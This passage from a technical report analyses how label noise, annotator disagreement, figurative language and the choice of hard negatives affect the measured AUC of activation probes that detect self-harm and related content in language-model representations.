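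*Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) uses the same relation to justify training on keyword labels, with the AUC written as a loss to minimise. The justification relies on the retrieved positives being typical of all positives. A keyword search for "suicidal" doesn't retrieve a typical set of disclosures, because it misses all those that don't use the word.

A high AUC is therefore weak evidence of good labels. Under independence, an AUC of 0.972 on SH-Detection would mean that $a+b$ is at most 0.056, so the labels would be very clean. If the labels follow a cue that the activations carry, the same AUC is compatible with many more errors.

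### Agreement is not accuracy

Annotation teams usually report agreement between coders as evidence of quality. Krippendorff's alpha measures this agreement as $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Neither term measures whether the labels are correct, and $D_e$ depends on how common the label is.

If two coders each mislabel a random 5% of posts, they disagree on 9.5% of posts. When half the posts are positive, chance disagreement is 50% and alpha is 0.81. When only 3% are positive, the coders still disagree on 9.5% of posts, but each labels only 7.7% as positive. Chance disagreement falls to 14.2% and alpha falls to 0.33, even though the coders are just as accurate. Alpha therefore cannot be used to rank the label accuracy of two corpora with different shares of positives, and an alpha of 0.49 does not mean that half the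 labels are wrong.

Alpha also measures agreement between individual answers, whereas the probe is tested on the combined label. A majority vote among three such coders is wrong on only 0.7% of posts. Coders can also agree perfectly and all be wrong. For example, if the guidelines do not say what to do with song lyrics and everyone flags them, alpha goes up. A team can also raise agreement by asking a coarser question. Antypas and colleagues first had coders distinguish hate speech from other conflictual language, then merged the two categories because agreement was low.

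Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) point out that annotation projects usually assume stable judgements, although people's judgements are rarely consistent over time. They ran an experiment on how time and language affect hate-speech labels. Asking annotators to label the same items again after a few weeks helps distinguish an annotator who wavers from two who firmly hold different views.

### Disagreement as information

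In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues that people give different labels not only because of mistakes but also because the task is subjective or more than one answer is plausible. This challenges the assumption, made so far in this report, that each item has a true label that coders sometimes miss. Plank also argues that treating all such variation as noise affects the data, the models and the evaluation.

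Collecting more answers and supplying more context can test which view fits a given task. Careless errors average out over more answers, and misunderstandings should become rarer with more context. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tried both for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the disagreements very often persisted. They also found that the uncertainty of the language models of the time did not match the uncertainty among people. X-Sensitive's three answers per tweet are too few for such a test, because a two-to-one split could come from a post that nearly everyone would flag or from one that divides people evenly.

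If disagreement is real, $a$ and $b$ have no meaning for contested posts, but the AUC still has a ceiling. Suppose that a third of the posts in a corpus would get a "yes" from 90% of people, a third from 50% and a third from 10%, and that one random person labels each post. The best possible probe, which ranks the posts exactly by these percentages, would have an AUC of 0.86, even though nobody has made a mistake. With a majority vote of three people, the ceiling rises to 0.92. If the team instead keeps one label per post and discards the contested third, the ceiling is 0.90. Labels can therefore look "clean" because the team discarded hard posts, in which case a higher AUC reflects an easier corpus.

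Even well-qualified annotators often disagree about hate speech. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets, with three people labelling each tweet. They agreed only moderately on the boundary between hate and other speech and most on the extreme forms, which is further evidence that errors and disputes cluster in the middle of the scale. Tonneau and colleagues also found that classifiers that could not reliably separate hateful tweets from others still ranked many of them highly, with around half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores.

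Some disagreement also arises because a single label covers several questions. Two people who disagree about whether a dark joke is self-harm content may still agree that it mentions suicide and that its writer is in no danger. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026) designed *VEILED-SH*, a benchmark of 10,003 prompts that express suicide, self-harm or distress indirectly, to take disagreement among practitioners into account. Its labels distinguish the writer's intent, the communicative function of the message and the response behaviour.

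The survey *Perspectivist Approaches to Natural Language Processing* describes weak and strong versions of this view. In the weak version, researchers collect and analyse every annotator's answers, and in the strong version they also train or test models on them. X-Sensitive's release makes both possible, but the probing study used only the combined labels.

Two labels for the same message can differ because a coder clicked the wrong button, which is an error, or because two clinicians read the message differently, which is not. Researchers can correct the errors and report the differences in interpretation as a limit on the score any probe could reach.

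### Errors in the training labels

The label-error formula assumes a fixed probe. Under cross-validation, the probe is also trained on the same faulty labels, which can lower its true AUC, $A$.

The effect is easiest to see for the difference of means. If $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average activations of the true classes, and errors are independent of the activations within each class, the labelled positives have an average of $(1-a)\mu_+ + a\mu_-$ and the labelled negatives $b\mu_+ + (1-b)\mu_-$. The difference is

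$$(1-a-b)(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

The direction is correct but shorter, while the random error in estimating it stays about the same. The probe learns roughly as much as it would from $(1-a-b)^2$ times as many correctly labelled texts. With $a+b=0.36$, the 320 training posts in each X-Sensitive fit would be equivalent to about 130 correctly labelled ones, which is few for a probe with 1,024 or more coordinates. Menon and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for other probes. With a flexible enough model, training on the corrupted labels leads towards the same ranking as training on clean ones, but the bound on the remaining shortfall grows by a factor of $1/(1-a-b)$.

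If training errors also lowered the probes' true AUC, the 0.36 calculated for X-Sensitive is too high, and fewer wrong labels could account for the gap. Training errors might also explain why Qwen lost more than the others, if its signal was weaker to begin with, but this is speculation.

As an extreme case of label error, Mishra and colleagues shuffled the training labels of their medical probes, so that the labels carried no information, and retrained the probes. The AUC fell from between 0.71 and 0.77 to a mean of 0.488 over all layers. But at the best layer for each model and style of text, it was still between 0.50 and 0.62, which shows how much choosing a layer after seeing the results can inflate the score of a probe that has learned nothing.

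Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, studied the range between these extremes. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features, called latents, from a large dictionary. They tested whether a probe on latents performs better than a logistic probe on the raw activations when data is scarce or faulty. Their first experiments used more than 60 binary classification datasets and activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For the label-noise test, they flipped a chosen share of the labels on 1,024 training texts, trained each probe on them, and scored it on two versions of the test set, one clean and one with the same share of labels flipped.

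When the test labels were clean, ordinary logistic probes tolerated a good deal of noise in the training labels before their scores fell sharply, generally at a lower noise level than for probes on latents. Probes on latents scored higher on more than 40% of the datasets when 30% of the training labels were wrong, and on more than 60% at higher error rates. The proposed explanation was that a probe restricted to 100 latents has less freedom to fit wrong labels. In the expanded work for the paper, however, probes on latents did not consistently beat the ordinary ones, and Kantamneni and colleagues no longer recommended them.

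The design's use of two test sets, one with clean labels and one with corrupted labels, is the part most relevant to other probing studies. With 30% of the labels flipped in both classes, no probe can have an expected AUC above 0.70 on the corrupted test set. A probe with an AUC of 0.95 on clean labels would get about 0.68. A researcher who had only the corrupted labels would conclude that the model barely represents the property, when most of the drop in AUC comes from errors in the test labels.

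The same project also examined natural label noise in CoLA, a widely used corpus of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. The combined judgement of five linguistics doctoral students differs from CoLA's labels on 13% of sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three large language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences and took the majority answer as the corrected label. Where the original and corrected labels differed, a classifier that used a single latent matched the corrected labels better than the other probes did. They later found that ordinary logistic regression did as well in such case studies. The corrected labels were not fully reliable either, because they depended on the prompt. When simply asked to rate acceptability, the models made basic mistakes, such as accepting sentences without a full stop.

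Other recent experiments fine-tune the language model on faulty labels, which changes the activations as well as the classifier. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports these accuracies, in per cent, for classifying the sentiment of Yelp reviews.

| Model | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
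| Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

As with probes, scores fall slightly at first, then steeply as label noise nears 50%. Llama-2 scored higher with 30% label noise than with clean labels, which suggests that differences of a few points between runs mean little.

In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) examined where label noise damages a network. In large enough image classifiers, moderate label noise left the hidden layers almost as informative as clean labels did, and mainly harmed the final layer before the output. These were small networks trained on digits and photographs, so the comparison with language models is loose. But a probe is itself a final layer on top of a frozen network, so it too could fail under noisy labels even if the representation underneath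 is good.

### Injected errors and real ones

Random label flips are easy to study but do less harm than the mistakes that annotators make. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared the two. They fine-tuned a 395-million-parameter text classifier on 2,818 synthetic examples and tested it on 1,065 others with unchanged labels. Replacing 10% of the training labels with random wrong ones had no detectable effect, but accuracy fell by 3.4 points at 20% and by 8.7 points at 40%. Replacing 20% of the labels with the wrong answer that models trained on clean labels rated most likely lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, more than twice the drop from random errors at the same rate.

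Khan and Misri ran each noisy condition only once, and they used the test items to help choose the tempting answers, which may exaggerate the difference. They also had an independent model label the test items, and its labels differed from the existing ones on 3.5% of them. Where the disagreement was over which option to choose from a list, the model picked the tempting one about half the time. Natural errors in their data therefore seem to fall between the two kinds they injected. A 2022 study by Zhu and colleagues similarly found that BERT, an early language model, tolerated synthetic label noise but did much worse under realistic noise that depends on the text.

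Theory is more encouraging. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) considers errors that become more likely as a text gets closer to the boundary between the classes. If the two flip rates for every text add up to less than one, texts that are more likely to be positive are also more likely to be labelled positive, so a probe with unlimited data could recover the correct ranking from the noisy labels. With only a few hundred posts, noise near the boundary is harmful because those posts contain most of the information about where the boundary is. The theorem also doesn't cover errors that follow an unrelated cue, such as a keyword.

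Real labelling errors can also affect only one class. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a study of probes that locate faulty steps in a model's reasoning, the stored labels mark some correct answers as incorrect. If "incorrect" is the positive class, this raises $a$ and leaves $b$ unchanged. The formula still applies if the misgraded answers are typical of correct answers. But if a grading program mainly rejects correct answers that are in an unusual format, a probe can learn to detect the format instead of incorrectness.

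### Correcting labels and scores

For X-Sensitive, a researcher can start without new annotation by rebuilding the labels from the individual answers under a majority vote, and again with contested posts left out, and rerunning the probes each time. If the AUC hardly changes, the aggregation rule accounts for little of the gap.

Re-annotating the test posts is the most direct remedy. Having five new coders label each of the 400 posts would take 2,000 answers. At 20 seconds per answer and the average of $12 an hour that Antypas and colleagues paid, that would cost about $130 before platform fees. Clinicians would cost far more, and so would the training and written guidelines that Tonneau and colleagues recommend alongside multiple independent reviews. The new labels are worth having only if the new procedure is better than the old one, with more answers per post or a narrower question. The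 coders must not see the probe's scores. They should also relabel either a random sample or the whole test set, because if they recheck only the posts that the probe got wrong, every correction moves a label towards the probe's score and the AUC can only go up.

Confident learning, a method developed by Northcutt and colleagues, looks for label errors automatically. It trains a classifier by cross-validation and computes, for each class, the average probability that the classifier assigns to that class on texts with that label. A text with one label is suspect if its probability for the other class exceeds that class's average. The method takes some computing time and works well for finding texts that a person should check. Using it to delete test posts is dangerous, because it cannot distinguish a wrong label from a correct label on a hard post. In the six-post example, deleting the advocacy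 post that outranks a positive would raise the AUC from 0.89 to 1. It is safer to clean only the training folds, preferably with a classifier other than the probe under study.

Soft labels preserve disagreement between coders. If two of three coders said "yes", the post counts as two-thirds positive and one-third negative in the logistic loss and, optionally, in the AUC. This requires the individual answers, and three coders give only a coarse estimate of how a larger group would divide. One can also model each annotator separately and combine the predictions. Shahriar and Solorio (2023), in *SafeWebUH at SemEval-2023 Task 11*, did this with BERT on four datasets of derogatory text. Their cross-entropy, which measures how badly predicted shares match the real ones, was on average 0.21 lower than with direct training on soft labels. That approach is hardly feasible for self-harm in X-Sensitive,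 because its 523 coders gave at least 24,000 sets of answers, or about 46 tweets each on average, of which one or two would involve self-harm.

The last option is to leave the labels alone and correct the score, by solving the formula for the true AUC:

$$A = \tfrac12 + \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{observed}} - \tfrac12}{1-a-b}$$

If $a+b$ were 0.20 on X-Sensitive, the observed AUC of 0.804 would be corrected to 0.88. The corrected value would be 0.84 if $a+b$ were 0.10 and 0.93 if it were 0.30, so a rough guess at the error rates is not precise enough for this correction. The correction also widens the AUC's margin of error, by a quarter when $a+b$ is 0.20. At 0.40, the corrected AUC would be just above 1, which is impossible, so either the estimate of $a+b$ would be too high or the label errors would depend on the probe's score.

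Menon and colleagues show that $a$ and $b$ cannot be estimated from the noisy data alone without further assumptions. One can assume, for instance, that some posts are certainly positive and others certainly negative, and estimate the error rates from the highest and lowest probabilities that a classifier assigns. That is a strong assumption for a corpus full of ambiguous posts, and the method needs a well-calibrated classifier. The alternative is to re-annotate a random sample from each labelled class. With 200 posts per class and true rates of 0.10 each, the standard error of $a+b$ is 0.03, which is small enough to be useful. But 200 per class is the whole X-Sensitive sample, and a researcher who has relabelled all of it can compute the AUC directly from the new labels, without assuming that the errors are independent of the scores. The correction is therefore useful mainly for test sets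 too large to relabel.

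## Figurative language in the corpus

Figurative posts, which use metaphor, idiom, irony or exaggeration, are among the most likely to cause disagreement between annotators. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros name figurative language as one reason for the lower scores on X-Sensitive, where it was common among the self-harm posts that their probes missed.

Figurative language can lower a probe's AUC in three ways. Positive examples may express the concept without its usual words, control examples may use those words without expressing the concept, and annotators may disagree about what a writer means. Each problem has a different remedy, so a researcher needs to know which ones are present.

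### Positives without the usual words

Someone who writes "time to turn the lights off for good" may be disclosing a suicidal thought without using any word that people associate with suicide. A probe trained mostly on literal disclosures could easily give this post a low score. Suppose literal positives have an AUC of 0.97 against the controls and figurative positives an AUC of 0.65. (These values are illustrative, not measured.) If a share $f$ of the positives is figurative, the mixture identity gives

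$$\text{AUC} = 0.97\,(1-f) + 0.65\,f = 0.97 - 0.32\,f$$

A figurative share of 5% gives an AUC of 0.954, and a share of 50% gives 0.81, so a few metaphors have little effect. With these values, X-Sensitive's figurative share would have to exceed SH-Detection's by 45 to 69 percentage points, depending on the model, to produce the gap in the self-harm study. Even if the probes ranked figurative positives no better than chance, the difference would have to be 31 to 47 points.

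That share of figurative tweets seems high for a corpus built by keyword search, because a self-harm tweet with none of the 734 self-harm keywords could enter X-Sensitive only by matching a keyword for another category. The share could still be high, since a tweet can contain a keyword and be figurative, but someone would have to count the tweets to find out.

Some evidence from memes suggests that figurative wording hides severity. Chen, Carrotte and colleagues (2026), in *FigSIM*, collected 1,049 suicide memes from a Reddit forum. Annotators rated each meme's severity on a six-step scale based on a clinical one, and separately tagged metaphors, puns and irony. Microsoft's Azure moderation service tended to give figurative memes lower self-harm scores than literal memes of the same severity. Matching on severity matters because figurative memes might otherwise score lower simply for being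 less serious. The classifiers that Chen and colleagues tested also underestimated the more severe memes, especially the figurative ones. But only 146 memes had no figurative tag, so there were few literal memes at each severity level. A meme's meaning also often depends on its image, which a text probe never receives.

### Exaggeration among the controls

"This homework is killing me" uses the vocabulary of death but doesn't express a wish to die. If such posts are among the controls, a probe that relies on vocabulary ranks them too high. Suppose literal positives have an AUC of 0.85 against controls that exaggerate in this way and 0.97 against the other controls. If 20% of the controls exaggerate and none of the positives are figurative, the overall AUC is 0.946.

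The worst pairs combine a figurative positive with an exaggerating control. The joke contains the alarming words and the disclosure doesn't, so the probe may well rank them in the wrong order more often than not. Let the AUC for these pairs be 0.40. If 30% of the positives are figurative and 20% of the controls exaggerate, the overall AUC is

$$0.56 \times 0.97 + 0.14 \times 0.85 + 0.24 \times 0.65 + 0.06 \times 0.40 = 0.84$$

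Most of that loss comes from the figurative positives, which alone would bring the AUC down to 0.874.

Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros suggest that figurative language also makes X-Sensitive's negatives subtler, but their error analysis doesn't really support this. The controls that their probes wrongly ranked high were mostly mental-health advocacy, posts that open with a content warning, and descriptions of someone else's crisis. These posts use crisis vocabulary literally, so jokes and hyperbole don't explain why they are difficult controls.

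### Disagreement about intent

One post in SHINES, a self-harm dataset, describes an inner garden overgrown with "weeds of worry and thorns of fear", where the thorns keep pricking the writer and "drawing blood". The post's label is non-self-harm. That label is defensible because the whole post is an extended metaphor for anxiety, but a reader could also take the blood as a reference to cutting.

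Even a fair amount of such disagreement lowers the AUC ceiling only slightly for a probe that gives the contested posts middling scores. Suppose 20% of the posts in each class are figurative posts with labels no better than a coin toss, and all the other labels are correct. A probe that scores the contested posts above every clear control and below every clear positive can misrank only pairs of two contested posts. These are 4% of all pairs, and the probe ranks half of them correctly by chance, so its AUC is 0.98. A probe that scores half the contested posts like clear positives and the other half like clear controls has an AUC of 0.90, which is also the ceiling from the label-error formula with $a+b = 0.20$.

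The aggregation rule partly determines which of the three problems a figurative post causes. Under X-Sensitive's rule, a metaphorical disclosure that only two of three coders recognise may end up among the controls, and a probe that classifies it as a disclosure is then marked wrong.

The two annotators of each FigSIM meme agreed less on the figurative tags than on severity. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance as Krippendorff's alpha does, was 0.56 for the tags and 0.65 for severity. These figures don't show whether people disagree more about figurative posts, because they compare two questions about the same memes. Irony may be difficult to recognise even when everyone agrees on how severe a meme is. A better test would compare agreement on severity between the literal memes and the figurative ones.

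### Casual and serious mentions in SHINES

*Just a Scratch* (Ghosh, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHINES, a dataset for separating casual mentions of self-harm from serious intent. Of its 5,206 posts, 2,499 have the self-harm label and 2,707 do not. Most come from Reddit, but ChatGPT-3.5 wrote 1,000 of them, half for each class. Three annotators labelled each post, and the majority decided its label. Their agreement was 0.78 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

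The annotators also marked up to three phrases in each post as casual mentions and up to three as serious intent. In a typical casual mention, a writer whose boss assigns another pointless task threatens to "bang my head against the wall". The annotators agreed less on the phrases than their agreement on the labels would suggest, with an F1 of 0.66 for casual mentions and 0.69 for serious intent, though F1 is not on the same scale as the kappa used for the labels.

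Ghosh and colleagues tested three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two of them specialised in mental health. They also listed the usual meanings of 100 emojis alongside their meanings in posts about self-harm. The table below gives the F1 scores for self-harm classification.

| Setting | Llama 3 | Mental-Alpaca | MentalLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
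| A few examples in the prompt | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuned on the labels | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Fine-tuned on labels and marked phrases | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuned on labels, with the emoji table | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Fine-tuned on both, with the emoji table | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Training a model to find the casual and serious phrases added at most 0.02 to the score by itself, and 0.02 to 0.03 when the model also had the emoji table. Identifying the joking phrase apparently helps a little, but ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement.

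In SHINES, the tags for casual mention and serious intent almost duplicate the self-harm label. All 2,707 posts without the label contain a casual mention, and none contains a phrase marked as serious intent. Of the posts with the label, 2,488 contain serious intent and only 34 contain a casual mention. A probe's AUC for "casual against serious" would therefore measure nearly the same thing as its AUC for self-harm.

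The marked phrases are more useful than the tags. A researcher could sort the controls by whether the casual phrase names an injury or death, then score the same positives against each group. The difference in AUC would estimate how much exaggeration lowers the probe's score. A researcher could also read the activation at the end of the marked phrase instead of the end of the post, to test whether the model already distinguishes a joking "hurt myself" from a serious one there or needs further context. Both tests should leave out the synthetic posts, because the prompt for the synthetic controls specified joking mentions of self-harm. Annotators could barely tell synthetic posts from real ones, but a probe might be better at it.

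Posts with serious intent can also use figurative language. One such post in SHINES compares the writer's pain to a dark cloud that follows them everywhere. Emojis in the dataset are used metaphorically more often than directly in serious contexts (2,761 against 2,268), and less often in casual ones. A study that equated figurative wording with a lack of intent would misclassify many serious posts, so wording and intent need separate tags.

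### Metaphor probes on BERT-era models

Researchers probed language models for metaphor before the current kind of model became common. In *Metaphors in Pre-Trained Language Models*, Aghazadeh, Fayyaz and Yaghoobzadeh (2022) probed BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, each with 12 layers and about 110 million parameters. The probes classified a marked word in a sentence as metaphorical, like "won" in "We won the argument", or literal, as in winning a war.

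Probe accuracy depended far more on the dataset than on the model. On each of four English datasets, the three models' accuracies were within 3 percentage points of one another, but BERT's accuracy ranged from 69% on TroFi, a dataset of 51 verbs in the *Wall Street Journal*, to 88% on LCC, which draws mostly on web pages. Accuracy may have been higher on LCC partly because Aghazadeh and colleagues left out its weak and unclear metaphors. On TroFi, a BERT with random weights reached 67%, so pretraining added almost nothing that the probe could use.

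To compare layers, they measured how much the activations compress the labels, which reflects both how well a probe predicts and how much data it needs. Compression mostly rose over the first three to six layers and then fell, with a few exceptions such as RoBERTa on the two verb-only datasets. They explain this pattern by treating a metaphor as a contrast between a word's basic domain (war) and the domain of its context (argument). Information about the basic domain was strongest in early layers, while information about the context generally grew with depth, so the middle layers are the best place to compare the two.

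They then tested transfer with a multilingual model, XLM-R. Every training set had 3,838 examples, and the test set was always LCC's English one.

| Training data | Words covered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LCC English | nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs | 82.3% |
| LCC Spanish | same | 78.0% |
| LCC Russian | same | 78.0% |
| LCC Farsi | same | 77.3% |
| VUA POS (English) | same | 68.6% |
| VUA Verbs (English) | verbs | 67.2% |
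| TroFi (English) | 51 verbs | 60.5% |

Training on another language under the same guidelines gave 77 to 78%, while training on English under other guidelines gave 61 to 69%. This difference is not enough to conclude that annotation guidelines matter more than language, because those English datasets also differed from LCC in part of speech, domain and sentence length. LCC's sentences average 25.9 words, VUA's 19.4 and TroFi's 28.3. The VUA texts come from British academic writing, fiction and news, whereas LCC covers fairly similar topics across languages.

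Part of speech is probably not the main factor, because VUA POS covers the same word classes as LCC and did barely better than VUA Verbs. Topic is harder to rule out. The other three languages transferred well even though they lack the many sentences about guns found in LCC English, but the remaining topics overlap. The experiment supports treating guidelines as a serious possible cause when two corpora give different scores, but it doesn't show how many of the lost points are due to them.

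### Metaphor and idiom in newer models

Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, studied seven open models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used short sentences with a fixed pattern, such as "The welcome is warm" and "The book is a puzzle". To locate the relevant information, they copied activations from a metaphorical sentence into a literal one and checked whether the model's answer changed. Much of the information was at the full stop and the word before it, in the middle layers or earlier. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the activations at layer 11 formed two roughly separable groups.

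Li and colleagues found that the direction from literal to metaphorical partly carried over between nouns and adjectives. They measured how strongly adding it to the activations pushed Llama 3.1 8B from "literal" to "metaphoric". On noun sentences, the direction from the noun data had an effect of 0.45, compared with 0.25 for the direction from the adjective data. On adjective sentences, the noun direction also had a larger effect than the adjective direction, at 0.67 against 0.47.

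These results are encouraging for clean, isolated metaphors. Li and colleagues deliberately left out natural contexts, and they dropped a verb dataset because the models did too badly on it. A post that alludes to a suicidal thought for three sentences without stating it is a much harder case. Recognising that a sentence is metaphorical also differs from recognising what it means, which is what a self-harm probe depends on.

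Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how models process idioms in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, using sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". A model that continues with "old" or "sick" has taken the idiom to mean dying, while one that continues with "angry" has taken it literally. Their main model was Llama 3.2-1B, which the self-harm study used in its instruction-tuned form. Disabling parts of the first few layers at the idiom's tokens made figurative continuations less likely and literal ones more likely, so those layers retrieve the figurative meaning. At the token after the idiom, "because", the activations resembled the figurative meaning more than the literal one from about layer 4 of 16. The literal meaning remained available through a separate path to the output.

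Even a model with a billion parameters handles familiar idioms, and a token after the idiom helps the model tell whether it is meant literally or figuratively. A last-token probe may therefore do worse on a post that ends with the idiom than on one that continues after it. This is a guess, but it is easy to check. Models may also handle new metaphors differently from idioms, because a model can memorise an idiom but has to work out a new metaphor from context.

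There is probably no single "figurative" direction either. Yao and colleagues also tested their rhetorical-question probes across corpora, and each probe had an AUC of about 0.7 to 0.8 on the corpus it was not trained on. Yet when two probes ranked the same texts, their top-ranked examples often overlapped by less than 20%. Some probes detected a rhetorical stance that runs through a long argument, while others detected the phrasing of single questions. A probe could likewise do well on ironic posts and badly on metaphorical ones, and an average score across all figurative language would hide this.

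### An artefact or a limit of the model

When figurative posts lower a probe's score, the drop can reflect both a dataset artefact and a real weakness of the model. The share of figurative posts depends on the corpus. The AUC on the figurative posts alone, 0.65 in the first example, might reflect a limit of the model, but it might equally come from how the researcher trained the probe or where it reads the activations.

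In the test, two people first tag every text as literal or figurative without seeing the probe's scores. They also note the type of figurative language, since metaphor and irony may behave differently. The FigSIM annotators reached a kappa of 0.56, so a third person will probably have to settle many cases. The researcher then computes one AUC for literal positives and one for figurative positives, using the same controls for both, and one AUC each for literal and exaggerating controls, using the same positives for both. If the other half of the pairs also changed, it could cause a difference between the AUCs.

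If a probe has a low AUC on figurative positives, it may have had too few figurative examples to learn from. To test this, one can retrain it on equal numbers of literal and figurative positives, keeping the total unchanged. Contested labels may also be responsible, in which case the AUC should be higher on posts where every annotator agreed.

The layer that works best for the whole corpus may also be wrong for figurative posts, because it suits the majority, which is usually literal. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros found their best layers at the very end of each network, whereas the metaphor and idiom studies found their signals much earlier. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but plotting AUC by layer separately for literal and figurative posts would show whether the two groups peak at different layers. The layer for each group should be chosen on training data, since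 otherwise a small group's best score may be high by chance.

One can also compare pooling rules that use the last token, the average over all tokens, or the token just after the figurative phrase. Adding the same short ending to every post would let the last-token probe read from the same token each time, and would give the model a later token at which to process the meaning of an idiom at the end of the original post.

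Finally, the researcher asks the model whether the writer is disclosing self-harm. Each post's score is the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no", so the researcher can compute an AUC on the same pairs as the probe. The prompt should include a few examples, which raised F1 by 0.04 to 0.06 in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments.

| Probe on figurative posts | Model's own answers | Likely explanation |
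|---|---|---|
| Poor | Good | The model has the information, and the probe misses it |
| Poor at first, good after balanced training | Good or poor | The training mix caused the low score |
| Good | Poor | The model doesn't use the information when it answers, or the probe relies on a surface cue |
| Poor at every layer and with every pooling rule | Poor | A real limit of the model, provided that people agree on the labels |

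*Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing* (2025) starts from the observation that models' answers have limited diagnostic value, and that trigger words and irregular syntax can affect how models process metaphor. For example, a model might answer "yes" to every post that contains "die", which would make it appear to understand some figurative posts but not others.

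A real limit in handling figurative language is more plausible for small models. With four examples in the prompt, Mistral 7B correctly classified 64.5% of Li and colleagues' noun sentences as literal or metaphoric, and Llama 3.1 70B classified 90.5% correctly. All the models in the self-harm study are smaller than either, and the smallest, Qwen, had the largest gap between the corpora. That would fit a weakness on figurative posts, but several other explanations would fit equally well. Tagging the positives in both samples, about 500 posts, would at least show whether enough of them are figurative for such a weakness to explain the gap.

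## How hard the negative examples are

A hard negative is a negative example that shares topic, vocabulary or form with the positives. In a self-harm corpus, a joke about dying of boredom is a hard negative and a post about a football match is an easy one. A probe is much more likely to rank the joke above a real disclosure than it is to rank the football post above one. Changing the share of hard negatives can move a probe's AUC by more than 0.1, even if the model, the probe and the labels stay the same.

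### From random text to minimal edits

A probe can use any difference between positives and negatives, so the choice of negatives determines which shortcuts it can take. The table lists five kinds of negative, from least to most similar to the invented positive "I hurt myself again last night and I can't tell anyone".

| Kind of negative | Example | Shortcut it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | "Preheat the oven to 180 degrees." | None |
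| Same source, other topic | "We lost again last night and I can't watch anymore." | Platform, format and typical length |
| Same topic | "My therapist cancelled again and I've barely slept." | The topic of mental distress |
| Same keywords | "If a friend has hurt themselves, this helpline can tell you what to do." | Single words such as "hurt" |
| Minimal edit | "I hurt my knee again last night and I can't tell anyone." | Style, length and sentence structure |

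A probe can distinguish the recipe from a disclosure of self-harm just by detecting whether the text is a social-media post. It can exclude the football post because it shows no distress, and the post about the therapist because it lacks the word "hurt". The helpline post contains that word, but its tone is nothing like a disclosure. Only the post about the knee requires the probe to distinguish what the writer hurt. The controls in the self-harm study probably include several of these kinds, in unknown proportions.

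Similarity to a positive is only a rough guide to how hard a negative is. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) tested models that match images with captions, and compared handcrafted negatives with negatives mined from a larger pool. On the SVO-Probes benchmark, the correct match outscored the handcrafted negatives 79 to 91% of the time and the mined ones 63 to 74%. On another benchmark, SugarCrepe, the handcrafted negatives were harder for every model. These models are not activation probes, but a researcher who creates negatives by editing positives by hand should likewise check that they are harder than negatives found by search.

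### The share of hard negatives

Suppose a trained probe has an AUC of 0.98 against easy negatives and 0.70 against hard ones. If a share $h$ of the negatives is hard, the mixture identity gives

$$\text{AUC} = 0.98\,(1-h) + 0.70\,h = 0.98 - 0.28\,h$$

The AUC falls from 0.952 with 10% hard negatives to 0.812 with 60%. This difference of 0.14 comes entirely from the choice of controls and is about as large as the smallest gap between the two self-harm corpora.

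The mix of easy and hard negatives can also change which model looks better. Suppose one model's probe has an AUC of 0.99 against easy negatives and 0.60 against hard ones, while another's has 0.93 and 0.80. With 10% hard negatives, the first model scores higher overall, at 0.951 to 0.917. With 60%, it scores lower, at 0.756 to 0.852. The order flips when the hard share passes 23%, so two teams using different mixes could rank the same models in opposite orders without either making a mistake.

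*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which evaluates how well AI agents find features in sparse autoencoders, reports a separate AUC for each type of control and a combined AUC that weights each type by its count. Readers who expect a different mix of controls can compute their own weighted average from the separate AUCs.

### Training on harder negatives

That calculation keeps the probe fixed, but retraining on a different mix also changes the AUCs against easy and hard negatives. To see how, suppose the activations have two coordinates, topic and disclosure. Positives average 3 units higher than easy negatives on the topic coordinate and the same as hard negatives. They average 1 unit higher than both kinds of negatives on the disclosure coordinate. Each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 within each kind of text, and the probe uses the difference of the class means.

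| Training negatives | AUC against easy negatives | AUC against hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| All easy | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Half easy, half hard | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| All hard | 0.76 | 0.76 |

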